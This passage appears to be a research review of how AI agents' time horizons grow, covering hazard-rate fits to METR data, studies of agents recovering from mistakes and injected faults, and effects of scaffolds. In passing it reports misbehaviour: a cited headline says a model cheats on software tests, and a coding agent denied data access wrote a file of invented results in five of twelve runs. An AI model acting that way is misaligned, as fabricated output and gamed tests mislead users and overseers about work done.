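The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are an hour long, so its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where it rarely fails. This makes the last column look like a falling hazard rate, even though the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

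Ord described this problem in 2025 but did not return to it when he accepted Hamilton's result. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard rate. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a *k* of 0.53, which is lower than Hamilton's range for the leading models. Zhao also proved that a Weibull curve with *k* below 1 is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

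METR's tasks seem to vary this much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated how hard each task was for agents as well as how long it took people. A sizable share of the tasks were as hard for agents as a typical task that takes people 22 times as long.

The comparison with people is also flawed because METR fits a separate curve to each agent but combines people of different ability in one human curve. The table above would look the same if "easy" and "hard" tasks were replaced by strong and weak programmers. Pooling them would make the human *k* lower than any one person's. Some people also failed METR's tasks for reasons unrelated to the work, which would flatten the human curve if such failures were about equally common at every length. The lower human *k* is therefore poor evidence that people correct errors better than agents, though they may well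 do so.

Even without any mixing, human minutes are an imperfect measure of an agent's progress through a task. Suppose an agent fails at 2% of its steps and needs 30 steps for a half-hour task but only 60 for a two-hour task. It would complete 55% of the shorter tasks and 30% of the longer ones. A constant hazard rate per human minute would predict 9% for the longer ones. A Weibull curve through the agent's two results has a *k* of 0.5, even though the agent is equally likely to fail at every step.

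The mix of tasks in METR's suite also affects the curve, independently of what happens during a run. Fithian found a flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so a single smooth curve would be too shallow for agents whose horizons lie near that range.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task can control for differences in difficulty. Suppose a one-hour task has a constant hazard rate and an agent completes it 70% of the time. Two separate runs will both succeed 49% of the time, which is also the agent's chance of completing a two-hour task with the same hazard rate. These two probabilities match at any level of difficulty, so their averages over any mix of tasks also match.

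Zhao tests how hazard rates change within tasks by comparing the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed with single-run success rates on longer tasks. If hazard rates are constant, that share should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If they rise, it should equal the success rate at some length below two hours, because the second hour is riskier than the first. If they fall, the matching length should be more than two hours.

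In the January 2026 version of METR's data, the matching length for GPT-5 was about 83 minutes, with a 95% interval from 72 to 102. That suggests the hazard rate rises within tasks, whereas the Weibull fits seemed to show a falling one. Zhao repeated the analysis for many models and in many ways, and no interval lay entirely on the side that indicates a falling hazard rate.

A rising hazard rate would fit self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. However, Zhao's test assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one that keeps going, with the same mix of difficulty at every length. If difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs, the hazard rate would also appear to rise.

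The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent, but runs launched together might succeed or fail together because of a shared fault, such as a server problem. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches in the January data, the evidence for a rising hazard rate held for three of the five leading models that could be tested. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the evidence held for none of ten models. The paper is a recent preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, although Zhao checked the proofs and results. Its case against inferring a falling hazard rate from METR's curve is much stronger than its evidence for a rising one.

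Fithian reports that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and its runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Large differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length would produce this extra agreement.

### Why a lower λ fits every explanation

We can't tell from the fall in λ what caused the progress either. An agent could fail half as often by making fewer mistakes, correcting more of them, or learning to do steps it previously couldn't. With a constant hazard rate, each change would halve λ, double the horizon and leave *k* unchanged. Better recovery would lower *k* only if the agent became especially good at recovering late in long tasks. We would therefore expect Hamilton's finding that progress shows in λ and not in *k* whether agents improved in step accuracy,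 recovery or reasoning.

Ord also tried to use the growth rate of agents' horizons to infer how much the agents had improved. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days). Ord argued from similar figures that the hazard rate halves whenever the horizons double, even if that rate varies within a task.

Equal doubling times for horizons at different success rates suggest that the curve has kept its shape, but doubling the horizons means halving the hazard rate only when *k* is 1. In a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, doubling every horizon requires the hazard rate at each task length to fall by only 34%, since 0.5 to the power 0.6 is 0.66. Halving the hazard rate would more than triple the horizons. The growth in horizons can therefore overstate the reduction in failures.

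### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

If the causes of progress had changed over time, the curve might have changed shape. Fewer careless failures on short tasks would make it steeper, and better recovery on long tasks could make it shallower. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is a simple measure of this. With METR's curve, it depends only on the slope β:

$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

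Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons. A constant hazard rate on equally hard tasks would give a ratio of 3.1, and a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 would give 6.6. The invented mixture of easy and hard tasks has a 50% horizon of about 45 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10, a ratio of 4.5, although every task in it has a constant hazard rate. Zhao proved the same point in general terms. If METR's curve is right, a ratio of 4 or more is compatible with hazard rates that rise, fall or stay constant within tasks.

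The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon does not seem to have changed much. METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at least 5. That comparison rests on few long tasks, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

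Claude Opus 4.5 at first looked like an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave METR's original estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11, and concluded that the model's advantage lay mainly in longer tasks. Ord had expected its *k* to be more like a person's, which would have explained the gap, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise because there are few data for any single model.

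### How much depends on the fitted curve

METR's March 2026 post on its modelling choices suggests how such a gap could arise. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an agent unexpectedly fails a few of them, the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the data also do little to constrain the curve for the best agents.

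When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about 10 to less than 4.5. A handful of failures on tasks that take people a few minutes can thus make an agent look unusually strong on long tasks.

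Errors in the human times can have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. If a four-hour task is recorded as taking one hour, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

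METR gives the adjusted horizons for Opus 4.6 and the percentage by which the adjustment changed them, which is enough to work out the approximate ratio before and after:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Ratio after adjusting for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 6.0 |
| Standard curve with success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min | 9 | 5.0 |
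| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 5.5 |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 5.2 | 5.2 |

After the adjustment, all four ratios fall between 5 and 6, within the range Kwa and colleagues found for much older models. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. Still, the table gives little reason to think that Opus 4.6 fails in a different pattern from its predecessors.

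The last row matters most because it comes from the method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR tested each method by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the agents' success on the missing family. A single slope for all models predicted better than a separate slope for each, and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures. A single slope makes the ratio the same for every model, and its better predictions suggest that most of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise.

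METR warns that, for recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If one curve did both to the same model, a ratio of 10 between the 50% and 80% horizons would fall to about 3.3. Choosing another curve could therefore reverse an argument about causes that depends on one recent model's ratio.

The uncertainty is even greater at higher success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. An agent's rate of careless mistakes on simple work would show up most clearly at such high success rates, where METR's data provide almost no evidence.

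### What the Bayesian reanalysis leaves open

Moss also shows that the 80% horizon depends on its definition. It can be the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for that length. It can also be the length at which the agent's average success rate across all tasks of that length is 80%, and the hardest tasks pull this average down. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

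Moss first concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. METR researchers replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it fits the curve to all runs at each length, including those on hard tasks. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had used the first definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models. He suspects that Moss's figures are so low because Moss treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects estimates of how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and therefore of how much of the falling hazard rate a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain.

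The speed of progress doesn't identify its cause any better than the shape of the curve does. Moss fitted four growth patterns to the January data, including steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Steady growth would reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 and accelerating growth would reach it in November 2027, while the pattern that levels off almost never reaches it.

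Moss remarks that a trend with a break around the release of o1 seems to fit METR's longer record better than a straight line, but does not test this. Such a break would suggest that thinking models changed the rate of progress, but it would not show how.

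## Whether agents now recover from more of their mistakes

Newer agents seem to repair a larger share of their mistakes, but the most direct evidence comes from two models on one benchmark. The newer model also makes far fewer mistakes, and researchers can separate this drop from better recovery only by following individual mistakes within runs.

### Two ways to measure recovery

One way to measure recovery is to read transcripts, mark each mistake the agent made and note whether it later fixed it. This captures the mistakes agents make in practice, but it is slow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study whose annotators read through more than 63,000 steps in 1,794 runs. The method also scores each model on its own mistakes. If a stronger model avoids the easy ones, the rest will be harder to fix, so its recovery rate could stay flat even though it has become better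 at fixing mistakes.

The other method is fault injection, in which researchers deliberately cause a problem, such as a tool that stops responding, and watch what the agent does. They can test every model on the same fault, and they know exactly when it began. But an artificial fault may not resemble a natural one, and a broken tool isn't the agent's own mistake, so coping with it isn't strictly error recovery.

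*ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools in parallel, contains both real runs with mistakes and correct runs into which its makers inserted 14 types of error. Its harder level includes early mistakes that go unnoticed and spread to later steps.

### Mistakes agents make on their own

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,259 runs and found 1,403 mistakes. The agents fixed 725 of them without help. In the paper's dataset, ReInBench, agents recovered from 54.8% of mistakes on desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, and from 32.8% on Web tasks. We can't conclude that Web mistakes are harder to fix, because different models did the two kinds of task. The Web records also lacked screenshots, so annotators had less evidence that a repair had worked.

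Two language models separately marked where each mistake began, where the agent showed it had noticed, and where it had fixed the problem. A mistake counted as fixed once the record showed that the problem was gone or that the agent had found a valid way around it. Three researchers then checked every label and reread the whole run whenever the models disagreed. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced their judgments.

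In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to continue. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively.

For 172 of the 725 repaired mistakes, the annotators saw no sign that the agent had noticed anything wrong. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product. Not counting these repairs as recoveries lowers the overall recovery rate from 52% to 39%.

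Agents completed the task more often when they fixed their mistakes, but only if they fixed all of them. Among the 727 runs with at least one mistake, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they fixed every mistake, 18.0% where they fixed some, and 20.6% where they fixed none. One unfixed mistake often seems to be enough to make a run fail. The figures don't show how much fixing mistakes helped, because an easy task makes both fixes and success more likely.

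Coding agents show a similar link. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. In 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, the agent responded to an error signal before recovery became impossible. Recovery is a normal part of success for coding agents, but these figures don't show whether the agents have become better at it.

Duan and colleagues found that after repairing one mistake, agents repaired 76.0% of later mistakes of the same type and 47.5% of later mistakes of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time, which would be roughly the opposite of self-conditioning. But a type of mistake that an agent has already fixed is probably one of the easier types to fix anyway.

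### Fewer mistakes or better repairs

ReInBench includes two generations of one developer's models on the same set of desktop tasks:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 |
| Mistakes | 588 | 343 |
| Repaired mistakes | 268 (45.6%) | 226 (65.9%) |
| Mistakes per run | 1.93 | 1.01 |
| Unrepaired mistakes per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrepaired mistakes per run. It made fewer mistakes and repaired a larger share of them, and the table makes it possible to estimate how much each change contributed. The following calculation is not in the paper. The number of unrepaired mistakes per run is the number of mistakes per run multiplied by the share left unrepaired, so the improvement is the product of two ratios:

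$$\frac{1.05}{0.35} \approx \underbrace{\frac{1.93}{1.01}}_{\text{fewer mistakes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.544}{0.341}}_{\text{better recovery}}$$

With unrounded figures, the ratios are 1.91 and 1.60, which multiply to 3.05. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 1.115 = 0.648 + 0.467. By this measure, about 58% of the improvement came from making fewer mistakes and 42% from repairing more of them. With logarithms, the split doesn't depend on which change one counts first. They also match the formula for time horizons with recovery, which treats the two kinds of improvement alike.

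Kimi K2.5, the third model on these tasks, made 0.79 mistakes per run and repaired 60.9% of them. It made fewer mistakes than Sonnet 4.5 but repaired a smaller share, so it left 0.31 per run unrepaired, almost the same number as Sonnet 4.5.

The 58–42 split is a rough estimate. If mistakes were independent, the 95% range for the 58% figure would be about 48% to 68%, and the true range is wider because mistakes in the same run are related. Duan and colleagues selected 360 runs for each Claude model but, after checking the annotations, dropped 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and only 21 of Sonnet 4.5's. If the 56 dropped runs had contained no mistakes, the split would be about even.

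The split also depends on how annotators counted mistakes. They treated repeated failed attempts to fix a problem as part of one mistake, so an agent that ran the same broken command ten times would have one mistake, whereas another definition might give it ten. Runs also vary in length, and longer runs give agents more chances both to make mistakes and to fix them, so a per-step calculation could give a different answer.

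Easier tasks probably don't fully explain the better recovery. On the tasks where all three models made mistakes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its mistakes and Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. It is unclear from the data why Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often. It may have checked its work more or reasoned better about what had gone wrong. The 42% therefore can't be treated as a contribution from recovery separate from reasoning.

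### Giving different models the same mistakes

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) controlled for differences in the mistakes agents make. They took recorded runs on simulated Android phones and restored each phone to its state just after the agent's first mistake. Another model then received the history of the run and tried to finish the task. The 80 cases came from six agents, and people had checked the mistake in each one.

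Three generations of Google's Gemini Flash completed the following numbers of tasks out of 80:

| Starting point | Flash 3.0 | Flash 3.5 | Flash 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 32 | 45 | 41 |
| Just after the mistake | 22 | 34 | 43 |

Flash 3.8 was much better than Flash 3.0 at taking over a half-finished run, whether or not the run already contained a mistake. It completed almost twice as many tasks when started after a mistake, while its results from scratch improved much less. Lim and colleagues also started both models one step before the mistake in the 65 cases they could reproduce by replaying the recorded actions. Flash 3.0 completed 19 of these from before the mistake and 16 from after it, while Flash 3.8 completed 34 and 33, so the mistake itself made little difference to either model.

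The gap between generations also depends on the thinking setting. Flash 3.0 completed 33 of the 80 tasks after a mistake with thinking turned off, compared with 22 with it on. Using the higher figure would cut Flash 3.8's lead from 21 tasks to 10. A Gemini Flash agent also made 22 of the 80 original mistakes, so the set may be unusually hard for an early version of that model.

In the Qwen family, by contrast, Qwen3.6-27B completed 14 of the tasks from scratch and its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 36. When they took over someone else's recorded run after a mistake, they completed 25 and 26. A new generation can thus become much better at whole tasks while barely improving at finishing runs that have gone wrong. The older model did better when taking over a run than from scratch, presumably because some of the work was already done.

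The choice of scaffold made more difference than two generations of Gemini Flash. When Lim and colleagues ran Flash 3.0 in MobileRun, a scaffold that has the model reassess its situation and replan, it completed 54 of the 80 tasks after a mistake. Some mistakes, such as deleting an important file, are hard to repair by carrying on. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised success rates by letting agents restore an earlier version of their files and context.

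### What agents do when a tool fails

Agents are much better at noticing problems that come with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Each run included one of four deliberate faults. Three produced an error message: a tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed. In the fourth, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

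Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where it returned an error message and 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value with no error message. They did the same in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool had worked correctly, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. Telling two of the models to check every tool result did not improve detection.

To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether an agent's run after a fault left the files, bookings and other data in the same state as one of its own fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because agents don't always do a task the same way. After timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values, the match rate was between 59% and 61%, which is within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. The measure can miss some harm from wrong values,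 because an agent may leave all the data correct but report the wrong number to the user.

Agents made the same call with the same arguments three or more times in a row in fewer than 2% of runs with a fault. In between 12.5% and 22.2% of runs, they used one tool at least three times consecutively, but mostly with changed arguments. They therefore rarely repeated failed actions, which METR often found GPT-4 doing in its transcripts. However, the tasks and faults were different, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure a trend.

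In Kraishan's comparison, three thinking models recovered about as often as versions from the same families that did not think first. The thinking models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. This is weak evidence against the idea that thinking helps agents mainly by catching mistakes. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent's reply showed it, and a thinking model might have noticed without mentioning it. One of the three thinking models also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

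Faults can also arise inside the model. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated memory errors by flipping two bits in a randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The fault lasted the whole run, so the damaged model had to correct its own mistakes.

| Model | Task completed after a malformed tool call | Task completed after runaway output |
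|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

A malformed call is one the tool cannot accept. Agents recovered when they saw that the intended change had not happened, or when they checked the call against the tool's specification and corrected it. In runaway output, the model repeated one token until it reached its limit. No agent recovered from this because the benchmark ended the run when a turn contained no valid action. A scaffold that asked the model to try again might produce a different result.

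Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 recovered at almost the same rate, but the two generations are hard to compare fairly. Each run had a different random fault, and malformed calls were more than five times as common with Qwen3.8 as with Qwen3.6.

### The same error message in a different place

Recovery can improve even if the model stays the same. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models and varied how the scaffold presented an error. In their first study, the error was sometimes a temporary failure, and the right response was to repeat the call. When the error appeared in the tool's output, as it normally would, five of the six original models repeated the call no more than 37% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note beside the user's request, those five almost always responded correctly.

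But that change could also make a model worse. When an error could not be fixed, such as denied access, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped 95% of the time with the normal presentation. It stopped only 2% of the time when the scaffold removed the failed call from the history and added a note with advice to the earlier user message. When the scaffold kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, the model stopped 100% of the time.

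Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools. Success on tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The notes also included advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop, so placement alone doesn't explain the gain. The software gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors. Versions of the software that were told which fault the researchers had introduced did better still, by 17 to 19 points.

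On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the same change had no measurable benefit. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final result of a long task. In a small test with a coding agent, however, the change prevented a more serious failure. When a data service refused access, the agent with the change reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the change, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other 5.

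### A proposed law of recoverability

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula that predicts how well a recovery strategy works from its success rate and its cost. They first calculate an efficiency score, *ES*:

$$ES = \frac{RR}{1+\lambda C}, \qquad \text{predicted regret} = \frac{1-ES}{1-\gamma}$$

*RR* is the share of whole tasks the agent completes despite faults. *C* is the agent's token use as a share of the highest observed, and λ sets how much token use matters. Loss counts unresolved tool failures and token use, and regret is the agent's extra loss compared with the best possible strategy. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less.

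They set λ to 0.5 and γ to 0.9, so predicted regret is ten times the amount by which the efficiency score falls short of 1. One strategy, CRITIC, completed 78.7% of tasks at about 38% of the maximum cost. This gives an efficiency score of 0.661 and a predicted regret of 3.39, compared with an observed regret of 3.45. Predicted regret was within 5% of observed regret for all five strategies they tested.

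The derivation assumes that costs are limited, that the pattern of faults does not change over time, and that outcomes do not vary too much. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested the last assumption by increasing the variance of costs while holding everything else fixed. The formula was accurate up to a variance of 0.01, then underestimated regret, and failed once the variance reached 0.1. On three live online services, where the pattern of faults could change, the formula slightly underestimated regret, but they reported those results only in general terms.

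The close match between predicted and observed regret is hard to reconcile with how they measured regret. The best possible strategy is unknown, so they compared each strategy with the best one they tested. That strategy's own regret should then be zero, or close to zero if different strategies won in different settings. Yet the lowest regret they report is 1.87, almost exactly the 1.86 the formula predicts.

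Differences in regret between strategies don't depend on the choice of reference, and the predicted differences still roughly match the observed ones. Between the best strategy and having no recovery strategy, the predicted difference is 5.02 and the observed difference is 5.30. This agreement is less surprising than the word "law" suggests, because unresolved failures raise regret and also tend to lower the success rate that the formula uses to predict regret. The tests covered open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and did not compare successive generations, so they don't show whether recovery has improved over time.

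## How much scaffolds and tools contribute

Replacing one well-built scaffold with another usually changes a strong model's success rate by only a few percentage points, though the effect can be much larger when a scaffold cuts runs short or suits the model badly. When Lim and colleagues moved Gemini Flash 3.0 into the MobileRun scaffold, its success rate rose by more than it had over two generations of the model. Controlled comparisons suggest that gains this large are not typical. If they were, better scaffolds could account for much of the growth in time horizons.

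### Supplying tools and using them well

METR lists tool use among the causes of longer time horizons, but tool use can improve either because the scaffold supplies better tools or because the model gets better at choosing tools, calling them and using the results. In the date-conversion run, the scaffold let the agent run code, and the model had the skill to test its script on the examples.

A transcript doesn't always show whether the model or the scaffold is at fault. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) kept an agent's tools the same and changed only how the scaffold presented them. In the usual version, the scaffold listed every tool and the model called each one by name. In the other version, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a general command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but kept calling them by name, so the scaffold rejected the calls. This happened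 in 95 of 96 runs on medical calculations, where the model scored the same as in the usual version but used three times as many tokens. Its success rate at finding facts in long patient records fell from 88% to 74%. A reader of those transcripts might conclude that the model was bad at using tools, although it did better when the scaffold listed them.

Strong models seem to need few specialized tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 tasks rated hardest in SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 35 or 36 of them in each of three runs. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line changed the result by at most one task. An agent still needs some way to act on files, but tools beyond that minimum did little for this model.

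### How a scaffold can raise success

An agent's history grows with every command it runs and may eventually outgrow the model's context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that shortens old tool results. Once the prompt fills half the window, the scaffold keeps the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

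If the agent repeats a command and gets the same failure, the same scaffold inserts a message that points out the repetition and asks for a different approach. This targets the behaviour that METR labelled "repeating failed actions", and it could make an agent look better at error recovery without any change to the model. The scaffold also corrects or blocks a few predictable bad commands. Lewis tested these features only together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

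Another method is to check results before the agent builds on them. In Ma, Huang and colleagues' *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), one model plays three roles. A manager sets each subtask, an executor carries it out in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the resulting files or screen but can't change them. The manager marks work as done only if the auditor's findings support it. Using a fresh context for each subtask may also reduce self-conditioning.

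A scaffold can also save states that the agent can return to after a mistake, as AgentRewind does.

### Comparisons that find small effects

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the command line. They also reran setups without changing anything, which makes their comparison especially informative. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically reversed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup. Changing the model reversed 26%. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a scaffold change as after a rerun.

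No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Liu and Han also calculated that a test on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, so many published gains from single runs could be due to chance.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks:

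| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold mattered noticeably only for Inkling, which did worst in Pi. But the other two models solved nearly every task, which left little room for a scaffold to help. All three had million-token context windows, so they had little need for a scaffold to manage their history.

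Other scaffolds showed no sign of helping more on a harder test, where models had room to improve. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. They ran four models on 58 chains in mini-SWE-agent and in three other scaffolds. None of the other scaffolds increased the share of chains that any model completed on its first attempt. Across the twelve comparisons with mini-SWE-agent, the change ranged from zero to a loss of 29.3 percentage points, and five were clearly losses. Added features also did harm in Khanal and colleagues' note-taking scaffold, which lowered scores for several models.

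Outside information did help on these chains. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair, which raised completion by 1 to 22 points across ten models. That feedback came from hidden tests that an agent's scaffold would not normally have, so the gain counts as outside help rather than error recovery.

Having a model review the code was a poor substitute for those tests. Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of incorrect implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. Adding a model reviewer to a scaffold therefore won't necessarily catch more mistakes.

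Scaffolds affect token use much more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) quote Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring scaffold used 256.9 million input tokens, about 65 times the other's 3.9 million. In their own test of two models and three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks, success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

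The scaffold can also change how an agent fails without much changing how often it fails. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved about half the tasks in both Goose and OpenHands. In Goose, Vats and Golev classed 20 of its failures as reasoning failures, in which the agent typically stopped when it was stuck. In OpenHands, they classed 3 that way, and the agent more often submitted wrong work or ran out of turns. This is another reason to be cautious about METR's count of failures, since GPT-4 1106 and o1 ran in different scaffolds.

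### Comparisons that find large effects

Lewis's scaffold made a large difference when the context window was small. The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved with and without the package of features:

| Context window | Without the package | With the package |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

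With the smallest window, the package also helped three other models, including Devstral, which solved 53 tasks with it and 22 without. With the largest window, it made no difference to Qwen3.6.

Ma and colleagues report that their three-role scaffold raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop applications with the command line, from 51.8% in Claude Code alone to 80.7%. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was smaller, from 69.7% to 77.2%. These are the developers' own results, and some of the gain may come from the extra work the model does as manager and auditor. The auditor's task may also have been easier than reviewing finished code, as in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, because the auditor checked one subtask at a time against stated criteria.

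On public leaderboards, the same model's score also varies widely between scaffolds. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine scaffolds, from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. These comparisons are uncontrolled. The companies that submitted the results may have chosen different thinking settings, and they had an incentive to tune their scaffolds to the benchmark.

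### What reconciles the results

Context limits best explain Lewis's results. Runs without the package stopped as soon as their history filled the context window. In the smallest window, agents with the package took about twice as many turns, so it probably helped mainly by letting them continue. Even without the package, increasing the window from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 102, although Lewis ran the tests at different times and changed some of the software between them.

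Wang, Zhao and Ding found the same dependence in long web-browser tasks. When they limited each request to 65,536 tokens and stopped the scaffold from summarizing old history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate fell from 44% to about 5%, and its history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs. With the models' normal context windows, the scaffolds they tested summarized history in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarizing could explain little of the difference there.

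A scaffold can also score badly because of a poor adapter, the software that connects it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That difference is weak evidence of how well the scaffold helps the model think or recover from mistakes.

An agent may not deliver an answer even with a working connection. On medical calculation and record searches, Wang and colleagues found that the share of runs ending with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. When they compared only questions that an agent had answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. Most of the apparent difference in ability therefore came from whether the agent finished.

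The rest comes largely from particular pairings of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on Liu and Han's larger set was 8 to 9 percentage points below those of the other two scaffolds. One likely reason is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Responses hit the limit in 34 runs, and 33 of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

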